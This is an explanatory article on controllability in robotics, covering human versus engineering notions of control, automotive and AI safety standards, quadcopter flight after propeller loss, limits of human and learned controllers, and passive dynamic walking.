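# Controllability and uncontrollability in robotics: the limits of human control over autonomous physical systems

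## What it means to control a machine

The word "control" has two meanings in robotics. To a control engineer, a machine is controllable if some permitted input can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. Human control is the power of particular people to make a machine do something, or stop doing it, in an actual situation. A robot lawnmower can be controllable in the engineer's sense, because its two motorised wheels can take it to any spot on the lawn, facing any direction, and still be beyond the control of the person next to it. A guest standing beside it as it rolls towards a bed of tulips has no access code, cannot tell whether it will turn at the edge, and has perhaps two seconds to find the right button, so the guest has no way to supply the wheel speeds that would steer it away.

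Machines that regulate themselves are much older than robots. *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) mentions the water clock of Ktesibios, which had a feedback mechanism in the third century BC, and dates the first aircraft autopilot to 1912. The people around such devices were mostly their builders or trained operators. Self-driving cars and robots in homes and hospitals move among people who are neither, so lawyers and philosophers, as well as engineers, now ask who can control a machine and under what conditions.

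### State, input and feedback

The state of a machine is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it will do next. A slow lawnmower's state can be described by three numbers, two for its position on the lawn and one for its heading. A thrown ball's state includes its velocity as well as its position. An input is a quantity that a person or a computer can set, such as the speed of each wheel. It is permitted if the machine can deliver it, given limits such as the motor's top speed and the battery's remaining charge.

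A machine can be controllable without being able to move directly in every direction. The mower cannot slide sideways, but it can reach a spot one metre to its left by turning, driving and turning back. The definition concerns only where the inputs could take the machine, not who supplies them or how that person would know which ones to choose.

If engineers knew everything about the lawn, the mower's computer could run through a fixed list of wheel speeds without sensors. Engineers call this open-loop control, and Antsaklis remarks that it would be enough if we had complete knowledge of a system and its disturbances. Feedback is needed because of uncertainty. A feedback controller measures what the machine does, compares that with what it should do, and corrects the difference. Cruise control uses feedback to hold a car's speed even though the slope, road surface, wind and engine temperature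 vary in ways nobody could specify in advance.

Feedback is essential when a system is unstable, meaning that a small deviation grows unless something corrects it. A hanging pendulum with a little friction is stable because it comes back to rest after a push. A broomstick balanced upright on the palm is unstable, so the hand has to keep moving. An unstable system may still be controllable, as the broomstick is, but a person or a controller has to keep supplying input.

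One has to know of a deviation to correct it. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from a record of its measurements and inputs over some finite time. For example, a trolley on a straight rail is observable with a position sensor, since successive positions also give its speed. With only a speed sensor it is not observable, because the record gives the distance the trolley has covered but not where it started, however long the sensor runs.

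A system can respond to its inputs and still be uncontrollable. For example, when two identical pendulums hang from one cart, moving the cart affects both in the same way, so for small swings it cannot change the difference between them. This makes the pair uncontrollable. It hardly matters in practice, because friction makes the difference die away, and a suitable movement of the cart can bring both pendulums to rest. Engineers call a system stabilisable if any part of its motion that the inputs cannot affect settles on its own.

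If the two pendulums instead stand upright, like equal broomsticks on the same cart, the cart still cannot control the difference between their tilts, and that difference now grows. If the sticks start with different tilts, the cart can keep one upright but not both. Sticks of unequal length would be controllable in principle, because the same push affects them differently. Intuition is a poor guide in such cases, so for linear models engineers rely on a calculation called the rank test, which a quadcopter with missing propellers will illustrate.

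### Direct, supervisory and advisory control

People can influence a machine's inputs in several ways. Under direct control, a person commands the machine's motion moment by moment, as a crane operator does with a joystick. Under supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person watches, sets goals and may step in. Under advisory control, a person makes suggestions that the machine may or may not follow. The owner of a robotic mower might indicate through an app that the north lawn is dry enough to cut, and the software might check this against the mower's rain sensor before sending it there.

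Lane centring, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, is a clear case of supervisory control. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, notes in a safety study of lane-centring systems that the driver does not directly control the car's sideways position through them. The driver can switch the function on or off, or interrupt it by steering sharply, braking or indicating, though the response to each of these actions varies by manufacturer. A driver can also combine the two kinds of control, using the accelerator to control speed directly while only supervising the steering.

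Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, divide human oversight of AI in power grids, transport and other infrastructure more finely, into four modes. In the first, the machine makes decisions with no routine human involvement. In the second, a person monitors it and can override it. In the third, it needs a person's approval before it acts. In the fourth, people only set its goals, limits and rules. They regard the distinction between override and approval as the crucial one. If the person is distracted, a system that acts unless overridden will go ahead, while one that needs approval will not. Their scheme does not include a mode in which people give advice that the machine may reject.

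### Five conditions of control

None of these arrangements guarantees control, because a supervisor can fall asleep and a joystick can lose its connection. A person controls a machine in an actual situation only when five conditions hold at the same time. These conditions are a working checklist for comparing cases and have no official standing.

1. A suitable input exists. On sheet ice there may be no movement of wheel or pedals that stops a car before the bend.
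2. The person knows enough. A guest who cannot tell a mower that is about to turn from one that is about to drive on does not know whether to grab it.
3. There is time. A warning half a second before impact is no use to a driver who needs a full second to brake.
4. The command takes precedence. A passenger can press the door-open button of a moving lift for as long as he likes.
5. The behaviour answers to the person's reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner that stays out of the nursery only because its map is out of date is not respecting the baby's sleep, whatever the parents believe.

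A suitable input only has to take the machine from its present state to the outcome the person wants. Controllability in the engineer's sense is a stronger condition, because it requires an input that takes the machine from any state to any other. Knowing enough to control the machine depends partly on observability, but a person may have every measurement on a screen and still not understand what the machine is about to do.

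The time people need to resume control varies widely. One study that NHTSA cites found that a disengaged driver took about 700 milliseconds to respond with the steering wheel after a sound or vibration. Other studies suggest that it takes about ten seconds for the driver's attention to return to the road. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 19 metres in the shorter time and nearly 280 in the longer one.

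Limiting a machine's force can also give its human operator precedence. Some lane-centring systems can apply only a limited torque to the steering, for example 3 newton-metres in either direction, and the manufacturer may set the limit low enough for a driver to overpower the motor by hand. NHTSA notes that this may leave the system unable to follow sharper curves.

The fifth condition is the hardest to test and the most open to dispute. It comes from philosophy and is close to what participants in the debate on autonomous weapons call "meaningful human control".

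### Controllability in engineering standards

Engineers who certify products need definitions they can apply, and the two most relevant to robots describe different things. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines controllability by whether "the persons involved" can prevent a particular injury or other damage by reacting in time, sometimes with outside help (ISO, 2018). According to a note, these persons can include the driver, the passengers and people near the outside of the vehicle. A pedestrian who jumps aside therefore contributes to the car's controllability, even though she has no influence on its motion.

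Writers on automated driving tend to narrow this definition of controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces "the persons involved" with "the driver", and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. The original wording remains the accepted one, and *Controllability* (2025), an entry in CCAM Taxonomy's EU-funded glossary, repeats it as current consensus.

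The standard has four classes of controllability: C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable), and C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Analysts consider each possible malfunction of a system in a particular driving situation and rate its controllability, the severity of the injuries, and how often the situation occurs. Together, these ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, where D carries the strictest requirements, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. The requirements on the electronics become stricter as a malfunction becomes harder for people to control. For a malfunction that could kill, in a situation that is common on the road, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C, and C3 to level D.

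A C rating applies to a fault in a particular situation, with particular people in it, so the same machine can have many ratings. For example, if a brake fault makes a car swerve, NHTSA's analysts may assume that the driver can still steer, and the hazard may get a lower level than if the steering had caused the same swerve. The standard behind these ratings, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning systems but not the systems' nominal performance. It therefore does not cover a car whose electronics all work as specified but whose software mistakes a lorry for the sky.

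Automation makes the scheme hard to apply, because the scheme relies on somebody reacting. The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering association SAE, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout; at Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request; at Level 4 the car needs no driver under certain conditions, and at Level 5 it never needs one. For Level 2, NHTSA's analysts considered engaged and disengaged drivers separately, because reports of misuse had convinced them that drivers do not always watch the road. They rated a lane-centring failure at high speed on a divided highway C3 for the disengaged driver, and the hazard received level D. For Levels 4 and 5 they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262, noted that some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and assumed C3 throughout. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design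 for Automated Vehicles* generally assigns C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind or may never have learned to drive.

If every hazard is C3, the rating no longer distinguishes between designs. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore proposes to replace the driver's reaction with the system's own fallback capability, and the driver's understanding of the car with the ability of people outside it to anticipate what it will do. This may well be a sensible way to rate safety, but it no longer measures human control, since a car that always brought itself to a harmless stop would score well even if nobody could influence it.

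The second definition covers automated AI systems of any kind. The technical specification TS 8200 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes controllability as a property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". To have this property, a system must be able to represent its states to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, changing state as a result. These conditions resemble observability and controllability in control theory, but are stated as requirements on an interface. Time matters less than in ISO 26262. A transfer of control should ideally happen within a reasonable time, and time counts among the costs of control, but neither condition mentions it. A car with a clear display and responsive steering could therefore meet both conditions even if a fault that leaves the driver a quarter of a second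 to react is rated C3.

The controller need not be human. ISO/IEC TS 8200 allows "another external agent" in that role, so a robot that obeyed only a supervising computer would be controllable under the specification but outside human control. This is consistent with the specification, which describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight and does not equate the two.

TS 8200 also defines terms for failure. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. A system is out of control if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has broken. A machine that loses its connection can therefore avoid being out of control if it has a safe state to go to. For example, a lawnmower that has lost its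 network and stands still with its blade stopped is unresponsive but not out of control.

### Control by whom, and of what

Neither "persons involved" nor "controller" specifies who is in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make that question central to their account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that even those who write at length about losing control to AI rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because nobody can reliably win one.

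Control in this sense always depends on who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that sets routes for its trucks and wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time. Its drivers have their own goals, which are to steer their trucks along the routes and hand over the right parcel at each stop. The drivers did not design the brakes and can only check them, use them and report faults. If the brakes fail on one truck, its driver loses control of it, but the company, with fifty others on the road, may still deliver nearly everything on schedule. Conversely, if the dispatch software sends the whole fleet to the wrong town, the company has lost control of its deliveries even though every driver still controls their truck.

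The same is true of the lawnmower. Its owner, asleep upstairs, controls the length of the grass but not, at that moment, the wheels. A software update from the manufacturer can change how both the mower and the app behave. The guest in the garden controls nothing, so it would be little comfort to know that other people control the machine.

According to Chin and colleagues, being in control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to counter disturbances from the environment (which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety), and subordinate goals that agree with the higher ones. These requirements overlap considerably with the five conditions, which concern only the relation between one person and one machine. Chin and colleagues are interested more broadly in whether people can get what they need, and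 command over a machine is at most a means to that. They give the example of a farmer who has a good harvest but remains hungry because he cannot cook. People can therefore lose control because a machine disrupts their affairs, even if the machine gains no control over anything.

Chin and colleagues' definition has a weakness when applied to physical machines. It lets whoever sets the goal, together with the context, determine what counts as plausible and reliable, so an owner who expects very little of a robot counts as controlling it. A pedestrian also has a goal, to cross the road unhurt, but she has no say in how reliable the car should be. Any claim that people control a robot should therefore specify which people and which behaviour.

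### Two meanings of autonomy

Chin and colleagues also use the example of a thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C. It works without help, but a person chose the temperature, and it sets no goals of its own. Whether people call it autonomous depends on their profession. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) traces the disagreement to a technical meaning that developed within robotics, where autonomy means performing tasks independently. Philosophers use the word to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals. The two professions can hardly have a straightforward debate about the autonomy of machines when they use the word so differently.

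Antsaklis gives the engineer's meaning an exact form. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals, and under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve those goals by itself without external intervention. Its level of autonomy L is a product:

L = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

An airport train that runs between stations on a closed track has to cope with little more than changes in the number of passengers. A car making a trip of the same length through a city needs far more autonomy to reach much the same goal, because it meets traffic lights, pedestrians, bad weather and other cars that change lanes without warning. Any number given to a system's autonomy depends on how one measures its set of goals and the set of uncertainties it faces. Neither measurement takes into account where the goals come from. Antsaklis derives the word "autonomy"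 from the Greek for "self" and "law", but giving oneself one's own law is closer to what philosophers mean by autonomy than to what a train does.

Autonomy in the engineer's sense is compatible with human control. In Antsaklis's account, a machine is less autonomous the more intervention it needs, but people may still be able to intervene in a machine that needs none. An autopilot holds direction, speed and altitude through gusts of wind, and the pilot can switch it off. ISO/IEC accordingly treat controllability as important at every level of automation. If a machine chose its own goals, however, its behaviour would suit a person's reasons only as long as its goals happened to agree with them.

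*Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* also raises the problem of what makes a goal one's own, and suggests that the answer lies in having a body and continually trying to keep it stable. A lawnmower that drives back to its charging station when its battery runs low does something faintly like this, although its designer chose the charge level at which it turns back.

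## A quadcopter that loses propellers: what mathematics allows

The first of the five conditions of control is that a suitable input exists, and it is the condition engineers can most often check with pencil and paper. For linear models, they use a test that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published around 1960. The test helps explain how a small drone can lose half of its propellers and keep flying. But it doesn't account for the strength of the motors or how quickly a person or computer reacts, and engineers can use it only if they already know the machine's equations.

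### The rank test

A linear model with n state variables has the form

x' = Ax + Bu

where x lists the state variables, x' is their rate of change and u lists the inputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the inputs push it. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns include n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state at once. The columns of AB are the directions into which the system's own motion then carries that push, and so on. Powers of A beyond n−1 never add a new direction, so the list stops there.

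A cart of mass m on a level, frictionless track has two state variables, position and velocity. A force u directly changes only the velocity, so B = (0, 1/m). The velocity then changes the position, so AB = (1/m, 0). The two columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. A suitable sequence of pushes and pulls can bring it to any position at any velocity.

Now suppose the same force u acts on each of two identical carts on parallel tracks. The four state variables are the position and velocity of one cart, then those of the other. B is (0, 1/m, 0, 1/m), AB is (1/m, 0, 1/m, 0), and the remaining columns are zero. The rank is 2, but controllability requires 4. As with the identical pendulums, the input cannot affect the separation between the carts. If one starts slightly faster than the other, the gap grows for ever, so the pair is not even stabilisable.

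Making one cart heavier does not help, although unequal lengths did help with the two upright broomsticks. The heavy cart still accelerates in fixed proportion to the light one. Connecting one cart to the wall with a spring raises the rank to 4, because the carts' accelerations under the same push are then no longer in fixed proportion.

### Flying with missing propellers

A quadcopter has a propeller at each corner of a square. Two turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel. The craft climbs when all four speed up. It moves sideways when the propellers on one side speed up, which tilts the body so that part of the thrust points sideways. If one propeller stops, nothing balances the thrust of the propeller opposite, and the craft begins to flip over. The computer can slow that propeller, but the remaining two turn in the same direction and set the body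 spinning.

Larger multicopters, with six or eight propellers, can lose one and still fly normally. Robohub's *quadrocopter failsafe algorithm recovery after propeller loss* notes that this redundancy adds structural weight and reduces the payload. In 2014, Mueller and D'Andrea showed in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* that a craft with only four propellers can also survive losing one. Their controller stops holding a heading and lets the craft spin. It controls only the direction of the axis the craft spins around, which is fixed in the body.

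In equilibrium, this axis points straight up and the spin is steady. The vertical part of the thrust equals the weight. The propellers' torque on the body balances the torque from air drag, and this balance sets the spin rate. If the thrust does not point exactly along the axis, its horizontal part turns with the body and pushes the craft around a small circle. For a half-kilogram quadcopter missing one propeller, Mueller and D'Andrea calculated a radius of 8 millimetres. Their figures for the three kinds of loss follow.

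| Propellers lost | Thrust of each remaining propeller | Turns per second | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.05 N, 1.02 N and 2.05 N | 3.1 | Flight |
| Two, opposite each other | 2.45 N and 2.45 N | 4.8 | Flight |
| Three | 5.37 N | 5.7 | Simulation only |

They then applied the rank test to small deviations from each equilibrium. Four numbers describe such a deviation: two for the direction of the axis, and two for the rates at which the body rolls and pitches. With three propellers left, the computer has two independent ways to tilt the craft, and the system passes easily. With two left it has only one, since a difference in thrust between them can directly change pitch but not roll. The system still passes because the spin couples pitch to roll, as in a gyroscope. Without this spin, which the craft cannot prevent, the rank would be too low. A designer would have to avoid certain proportions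 at which the gyroscopic effects of the body and the propellers cancel, because the system then fails the test.

By tilting the axis and varying the total thrust, the computer can accelerate the craft in any direction, and so bring it to a chosen place and land it. It can no longer control the heading. Lanzon, Freddi and Longhi took a similar approach to the loss of one rotor, stabilising only the part of the attitude needed to reach a chosen point, usually on the ground.

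The flights matched most of the calculations. In one, Mueller and D'Andrea disabled a propeller while the quadcopter hovered at 2 metres. For the first 0.62 seconds the computer ran only two opposite propellers to build up spin, and then the new controller took over. The craft held its position with a visible wobble, moved a metre sideways on command, and landed softly about 21 seconds after the failure. Another craft took off and moved sideways on two propellers, but it settled about 2.4 metres from its intended height, apparently because propellers produce less thrust when the body beneath them spins fast.

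With three propellers gone, the equations still have an equilibrium that can pass the rank test, but the remaining propeller would have to produce 5.37 newtons and its motor could produce only 3.8. The experimenters therefore simulated a craft with motors twice as strong, and it was already spinning when the simulation began. Reaching that spin from a normal hover is also difficult, because a single propeller at the end of an arm tips the craft over much faster than it spins it. They did not consider the loss of two neighbouring propellers.

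A person can also fly the damaged craft. sUAS News' *Onboard quadrocopter failsafe* (2014) describes a version that does all its computing on board and whose only sensors are gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Because the drone turns several times a second, a pilot watching it cannot tell which way is forward. The team mounted blinking lights on the arms to mark a virtual heading, so the pilot can use the same remote-control commands as before the failure.

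This division of work between pilot and computer satisfies most of the conditions of control. The lights give the pilot enough information to steer. The computer makes the corrections that a person would be too slow to make; in the earlier flights it adjusted the craft's attitude a thousand times a second. The pilot decides where the craft goes and can steer it away from a crowd, but cannot stop it from spinning.

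### Parking a car that cannot move sideways

A machine that passes the rank test near an equilibrium is controllable there, at least for small movements and within its motors' limits. A machine that fails the test may still be controllable, because the linear model keeps only effects proportional to small changes and drops those that depend on products of small changes. Sometimes a machine can reach a place only through the dropped effects.

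A car at rest with its wheels straight fails the rank test. Its state consists of its position along the road, its position across the road, and its heading. The driver controls speed and steering angle. A little speed moves the car along the road, but moving it across the road takes both speed and a heading that is not quite straight, and changing the heading takes both speed and steering. The linear model drops these products of small quantities, which leaves a rank of 1 instead of 3. Drivers still move cars sideways into gaps every day. To shift a car to the left, a driver can do the following.

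1. Turn the wheel to the left and drive forward until the car points slightly to the left.
2. Turn the wheel equally far to the right and drive forward until the car points along the road again.
3. Straighten the wheel and reverse by the distance the car has advanced.

The car is now beside its starting place, facing the same way as before. If its turning radius is 6 metres and it has 1 metre of free road ahead, one round moves it about 4 centimetres to the left. With 2 metres it moves about 17 centimetres, because the shift grows with the square of the available length. A linear model misses this quadratic effect. Control theorists have a more general test, based on an operation called the Lie bracket, which calculates the new direction of motion that results from alternating between two others.

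Parking a car also rules out a kind of controller that works well elsewhere, a smooth feedback rule that calculates the inputs from the present state alone. In 1983 the control theorist Roger Brockett proved that such a rule can bring a machine to a chosen state from everywhere nearby and keep it there only if the machine can produce every sufficiently small velocity near that state, in any direction. No combination of speed and steering makes a car slide straight sideways, so no smooth rule of this kind can park it reliably.

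A human driver gets around Brockett's result by parking in stages. Whether she turns the wheel left or right at a given spot depends on which step of the manoeuvre she has reached. Parking software can do the same by switching abruptly between movements or by making the inputs depend on time. A suitable input can therefore exist without a simple rule for finding it.

### Why a person may fail where a computer succeeds

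A broomstick is fairly easy to balance on the palm and a pencil is nearly impossible, although both pass the rank test. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain the difference by comparing how fast each one falls with how fast a person reacts.

The unstable pole, p, measures how fast a deviation grows when nobody corrects it. After t seconds, the deviation has grown by a factor of about e^(pt). For a light stick of length l with its mass at the top, p is the square root of g/l, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1-metre stick has a p of about 3.1 per second, and a 10-centimetre stick about 9.9. If the person balancing the stick takes T seconds to react, the deviation grows by a factor of about e^(pT) before any correction begins.

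The same expression limits how well any controller can perform. The limit concerns the complementary sensitivity, which is the factor by which errors of measurement at a given frequency reappear in the motion of the stick. If the eye misjudges the position of the tip by 5 millimetres to and fro, and the factor is 2, the tip sways by 10 millimetres. For every controller that keeps the stick up,

peak of the complementary sensitivity ≥ e^(pT)

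The proof uses some complex analysis. Engineers extend the complementary sensitivity from real frequencies to complex numbers s. At s = p its value must be exactly 1, or the stick would fall. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−sT), which is e^(−pT) at that point, so the rest of the function must equal e^(pT) there. By the maximum modulus principle, the rest of the function cannot be larger at s = p than its peak on the axis of real frequencies, so that peak is at least e^(pT). On that axis, the delay shifts an oscillation in time without changing its size, so the complementary sensitivity has the same peak.

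With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the minimum peak is about 1.9 for the 1-metre stick and 7.2 for the 10-centimetre stick. A 5-millimetre error at the worst frequency would make the tip of the short stick sway by at least 36 millimetres, more than a third of the stick's length. Leong and Doyle think 0.2 seconds is probably too fast for a human and take 0.3 as typical, which raises the minimum peaks to 2.6 and 19.5. For a computer with a camera and a total delay of 0.02 seconds, the minimum peak for the short stick would be only 1.2. The person and the computer have the same stick and the same available inputs, and practice can help the person only by shortening the delay or reducing the errors.

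The minimum peak also depends on where the person looks. It rises when they watch a point below the top of the stick, with a cap blocking the rest from view. For a light 1-metre stick and a gaze fixed halfway up, it is multiplied by about 5.8, from 1.9 to almost 11, which is worse than balancing the 10-centimetre stick while watching the tip. Leong and Doyle recommend trying this at home with an extendable pointer. Poor information makes a shortage of time more harmful, and a better view can partly make up for slow reactions.

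A standing humanoid robot is unstable in the same way. Any unstable machine must also receive information from its controller at some minimum rate, however short the delay.

### Bode's integral and the X-29

One might hope to push the peak down by designing a better controller, but an improvement at one frequency has a cost at others. Engineers describe this with the sensitivity, S, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind. Where S is below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance; where it is above 1, feedback makes it worse. Hendrik Bode, who worked on amplifiers at Bell Laboratories, showed in the 1940s that the two must balance. Later engineers extended his result to unstable systems, for which it reads

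∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. The formula holds if the controller's effect fades quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in nearly every physical machine. For a stable machine the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification elsewhere, measured in logarithms. An unstable machine has to amplify more than it suppresses. Leong and Doyle prove a related inequality for the complementary sensitivity, with more weight on low frequencies, and compare its effect to a waterbed, which rises on one side when someone presses down on the other.

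Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, applied Bode's integral to the X-29 in his 1989 lecture "Respect the Unstable". The X-29, an American experimental jet with forward-swept wings, first flew in 1984. Its designers had made it unstable in pitch to improve manoeuvrability. In Stein's simplified model, the unstable pole was about 6 per second, so an uncorrected deviation would double roughly every 0.12 seconds. The control surfaces and their electronics could act effectively only up to about 40 radians per second.

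These figures determine much of the design before anyone chooses a controller. The integral must come to 6π, or about 19, and the amplification has to fit below 40 radians per second, because the controller has practically no effect beyond that. Spreading the amplification evenly over this range gives a sensitivity of about 1.6. But to fly steadily, the aircraft also has to suppress disturbances at low frequencies, up to about 3 radians per second, and this raises the sensitivity over the rest of the range to about 1.7. The corresponding phase margin, which measures how much additional lag the control loop can take before it becomes unstable, is about 35 degrees. American military designers normally required 45. Better software could not supply the missing 10 degrees, which would have required faster hardware or a less unstable aeroplane.

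No pilot could have stabilised the X-29 unaided. With p at 6 per second and a human delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum peak of the complementary sensitivity is about 6. The pilot chose the aircraft's course and its computers kept it in the air, much as with the damaged quadcopter. A pilot in this position cannot usefully overrule the computers by switching them off.

### When the machine has to learn its own equations

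All these calculations assume the machine's equations are known. Mueller and D'Andrea obtained most of theirs by ordinary measurement. They hung the quadcopter from three different axes and timed its swings to find its inertia, and they used force-sensor readings of its propellers' thrust. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, must get equivalent knowledge from data. This can work extremely well. In ASME's *Understanding the Limits of Machine Learning*, the control researcher Bruce Lee mentions robotic pilots that outperform people at drone racing. He adds that many of the same methods fail on simple benchmark systems, and that his research began with the question of why they do.

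One answer is that observing some systems yields almost no information about how they work. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of states with a motor at one end. The motor pushes the nearest state, that state pushes the next, and so on to the last state, which does not settle by itself. Suppose two such chains differ only in the sign of the last link, so the same push moves the last state up in one chain and down in the other. A controller that stabilises one chain will fail on the other, so the learner has to find out the sign. But each link passes on only a fraction μ of the push, and what arrives after many links is easily lost in random disturbances.

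The number of links matters through the controllability index, κ, which is the number of blocks B, AB, A²B and so on that it takes to reach full rank. It is 2 for the single cart and n for a chain of n states with one motor. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that any learning method that is to succeed on every system of this class, with a probability of failure of at most δ, needs N samples such that

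N × (average input energy) ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

Suppose each link passes on half of the push, the input energy is 1 and the learner may fail one time in twenty. A chain of 10 states then needs at least 250,000 samples, which a robot recording a thousand a second can collect in about four minutes. Like the shorter chain, a chain of 20 states passes the rank test, but it needs at least 260 billion samples, or more than eight years of continuous recording.

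Strong links between states can be as troublesome as weak ones. *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) studies the controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs, the type that steadied the damaged quadcopter. In its example, the states form a chain, and each passes double its value to the next. If the learner slightly misestimates the motor's effect, its inputs will be slightly wrong, and the chain magnifies their effects. The minimum data needed for a given performance grows at least fourfold with each additional state, so going from 3 states to 10 multiplies it by at least 16,000. This happens even though the chain is stable and the learner can measure every state. Lee's supervisor, Nikolai Matni, told ASME that the result was surprising because people usually blame such difficulties on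 poor measurements.

These results apply only to linear systems that are underactuated, meaning they have fewer inputs than states, and that have an unfavourable structure, such as a long chain. They describe the worst cases in that class and do not show that a typical robot is hard to learn. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the need for data stays moderate if the controllability index grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states and no link is too weak. Their example also assumes that random disturbances enter the chain only at the far end, and they leave open whether learning to stabilise such a system is as hard when disturbances affect every state. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) extends the analysis to controllers that measure only part of the state. Its lower bound has the same general form, so how much harder partial measurement makes the task has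 to be worked out for each kind of system.

A learner may also not need the whole model. According to *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025), if a method concentrates on the unstable part of a system, the data it needs grows with the square of the number of unstable modes and in proportion to the number of inputs, regardless of the total number of states. A machine with hundreds of states but two unstable modes could be quite manageable if the goal is to stabilise it rather than control it as well as possible.

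Another way to reduce the data a robot needs is to have it copy an expert, such as a person at the controls. Small errors then take the robot into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and both the expert and the learned controller are simple. If the system may be unstable, no learning method can rule out such growth in general. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, which suggests that an instructor should sometimes let the robot drift off course and show how to bring it back.

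Lee argues in a profile by Rorke (2024), *Bruce Lee*, that learning a controller from scratch for a complicated system may take more data than a physical robot can ever collect, and that it can be better to add an actuator or place the sensors differently. A second motor halfway along the 20-state chain would halve its controllability index, which, under the bound for weak chains, would reduce the minimum recording time from eight years to about four minutes.

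## A walking machine without a controller: what the body does by itself

The balanced broomstick, the X-29 and the damaged quadcopter all fall if their controller stops correcting them, but some walking machines have no controller. Toys that waddle down a ramp on two stiff legs, with no motor, sensor or computer, date back to at least 1888. In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer worked out their mechanics, following the example of the Wright brothers, who learned to glide before they added an engine. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a class of two-legged machines for which walking is a natural motion, much as swinging is for a pendulum.

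McGeer's test machine had curved feet and legs about half a metre long. McGeer (1988) compares its gait to that of a person on crutches, because a centre leg alternated with a pair of outer legs, which kept it from falling sideways. Its small motors only lifted the swinging foot clear of the ground. They wasted about 3 joules per step, while the walking itself used about 0.2. Later machines did without motors. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built an unpowered walker with two legs, knees and arms, which was 85 centimetres tall and walked down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second.

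### One step, and the next

At the start of a step both feet touch the ground, one leg pointing about 17 degrees forward and the other 17 degrees back. The front leg takes the weight, and the machine's momentum carries the hip up and over the front foot. The hip then falls forward in an arc around that foot. Meanwhile the rear leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum. After about 0.6 seconds the legs have exchanged positions and the swinging foot hits the ground. The machine loses some energy in the impact, but gravity has supplied that energy during the step because the machine has moved slightly downhill. On a slope of 2.5 per cent, McGeer's machine walked at 0.46 metres per second.

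Within each step the machine is an unstable pendulum that nothing corrects. *Essentials of Dynamic Walking*, a study of two-legged robots, treats this as harmless as long as the motion is stable over several steps. McGeer explains how that can happen with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. Each time a spoke lands, the impact reduces the wheel's turning speed to a fixed fraction η of what it was just before. If ω is the turning speed at the start of a step, then

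(next ω)² = η² × (ω² + c)

where c is the contribution of gravity, which is the same for every step on a given slope. A wheel that rolls too fast loses more at each impact than gravity returns, and one that rolls too slowly loses less. Any difference between ω² and its steady value therefore shrinks by a factor of η² per step. With η at 0.9, as in one of McGeer's examples, 81 per cent of the difference remains after one step and about 12 per cent after ten.

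A walker can deviate from steady motion in more ways than a wheel can. McGeer calculated three for his machine. An error in forward speed shrinks to 70 per cent of its size with each step, and an error in the swing of the free leg almost disappears at the first impact. A mismatch between step length and speed shrinks only to 83 per cent with each step and changes sign each time, so a step that is too long leads to one that is too short. Even this mismatch, the slowest of the three to shrink, loses more than four fifths of its size in ten steps.

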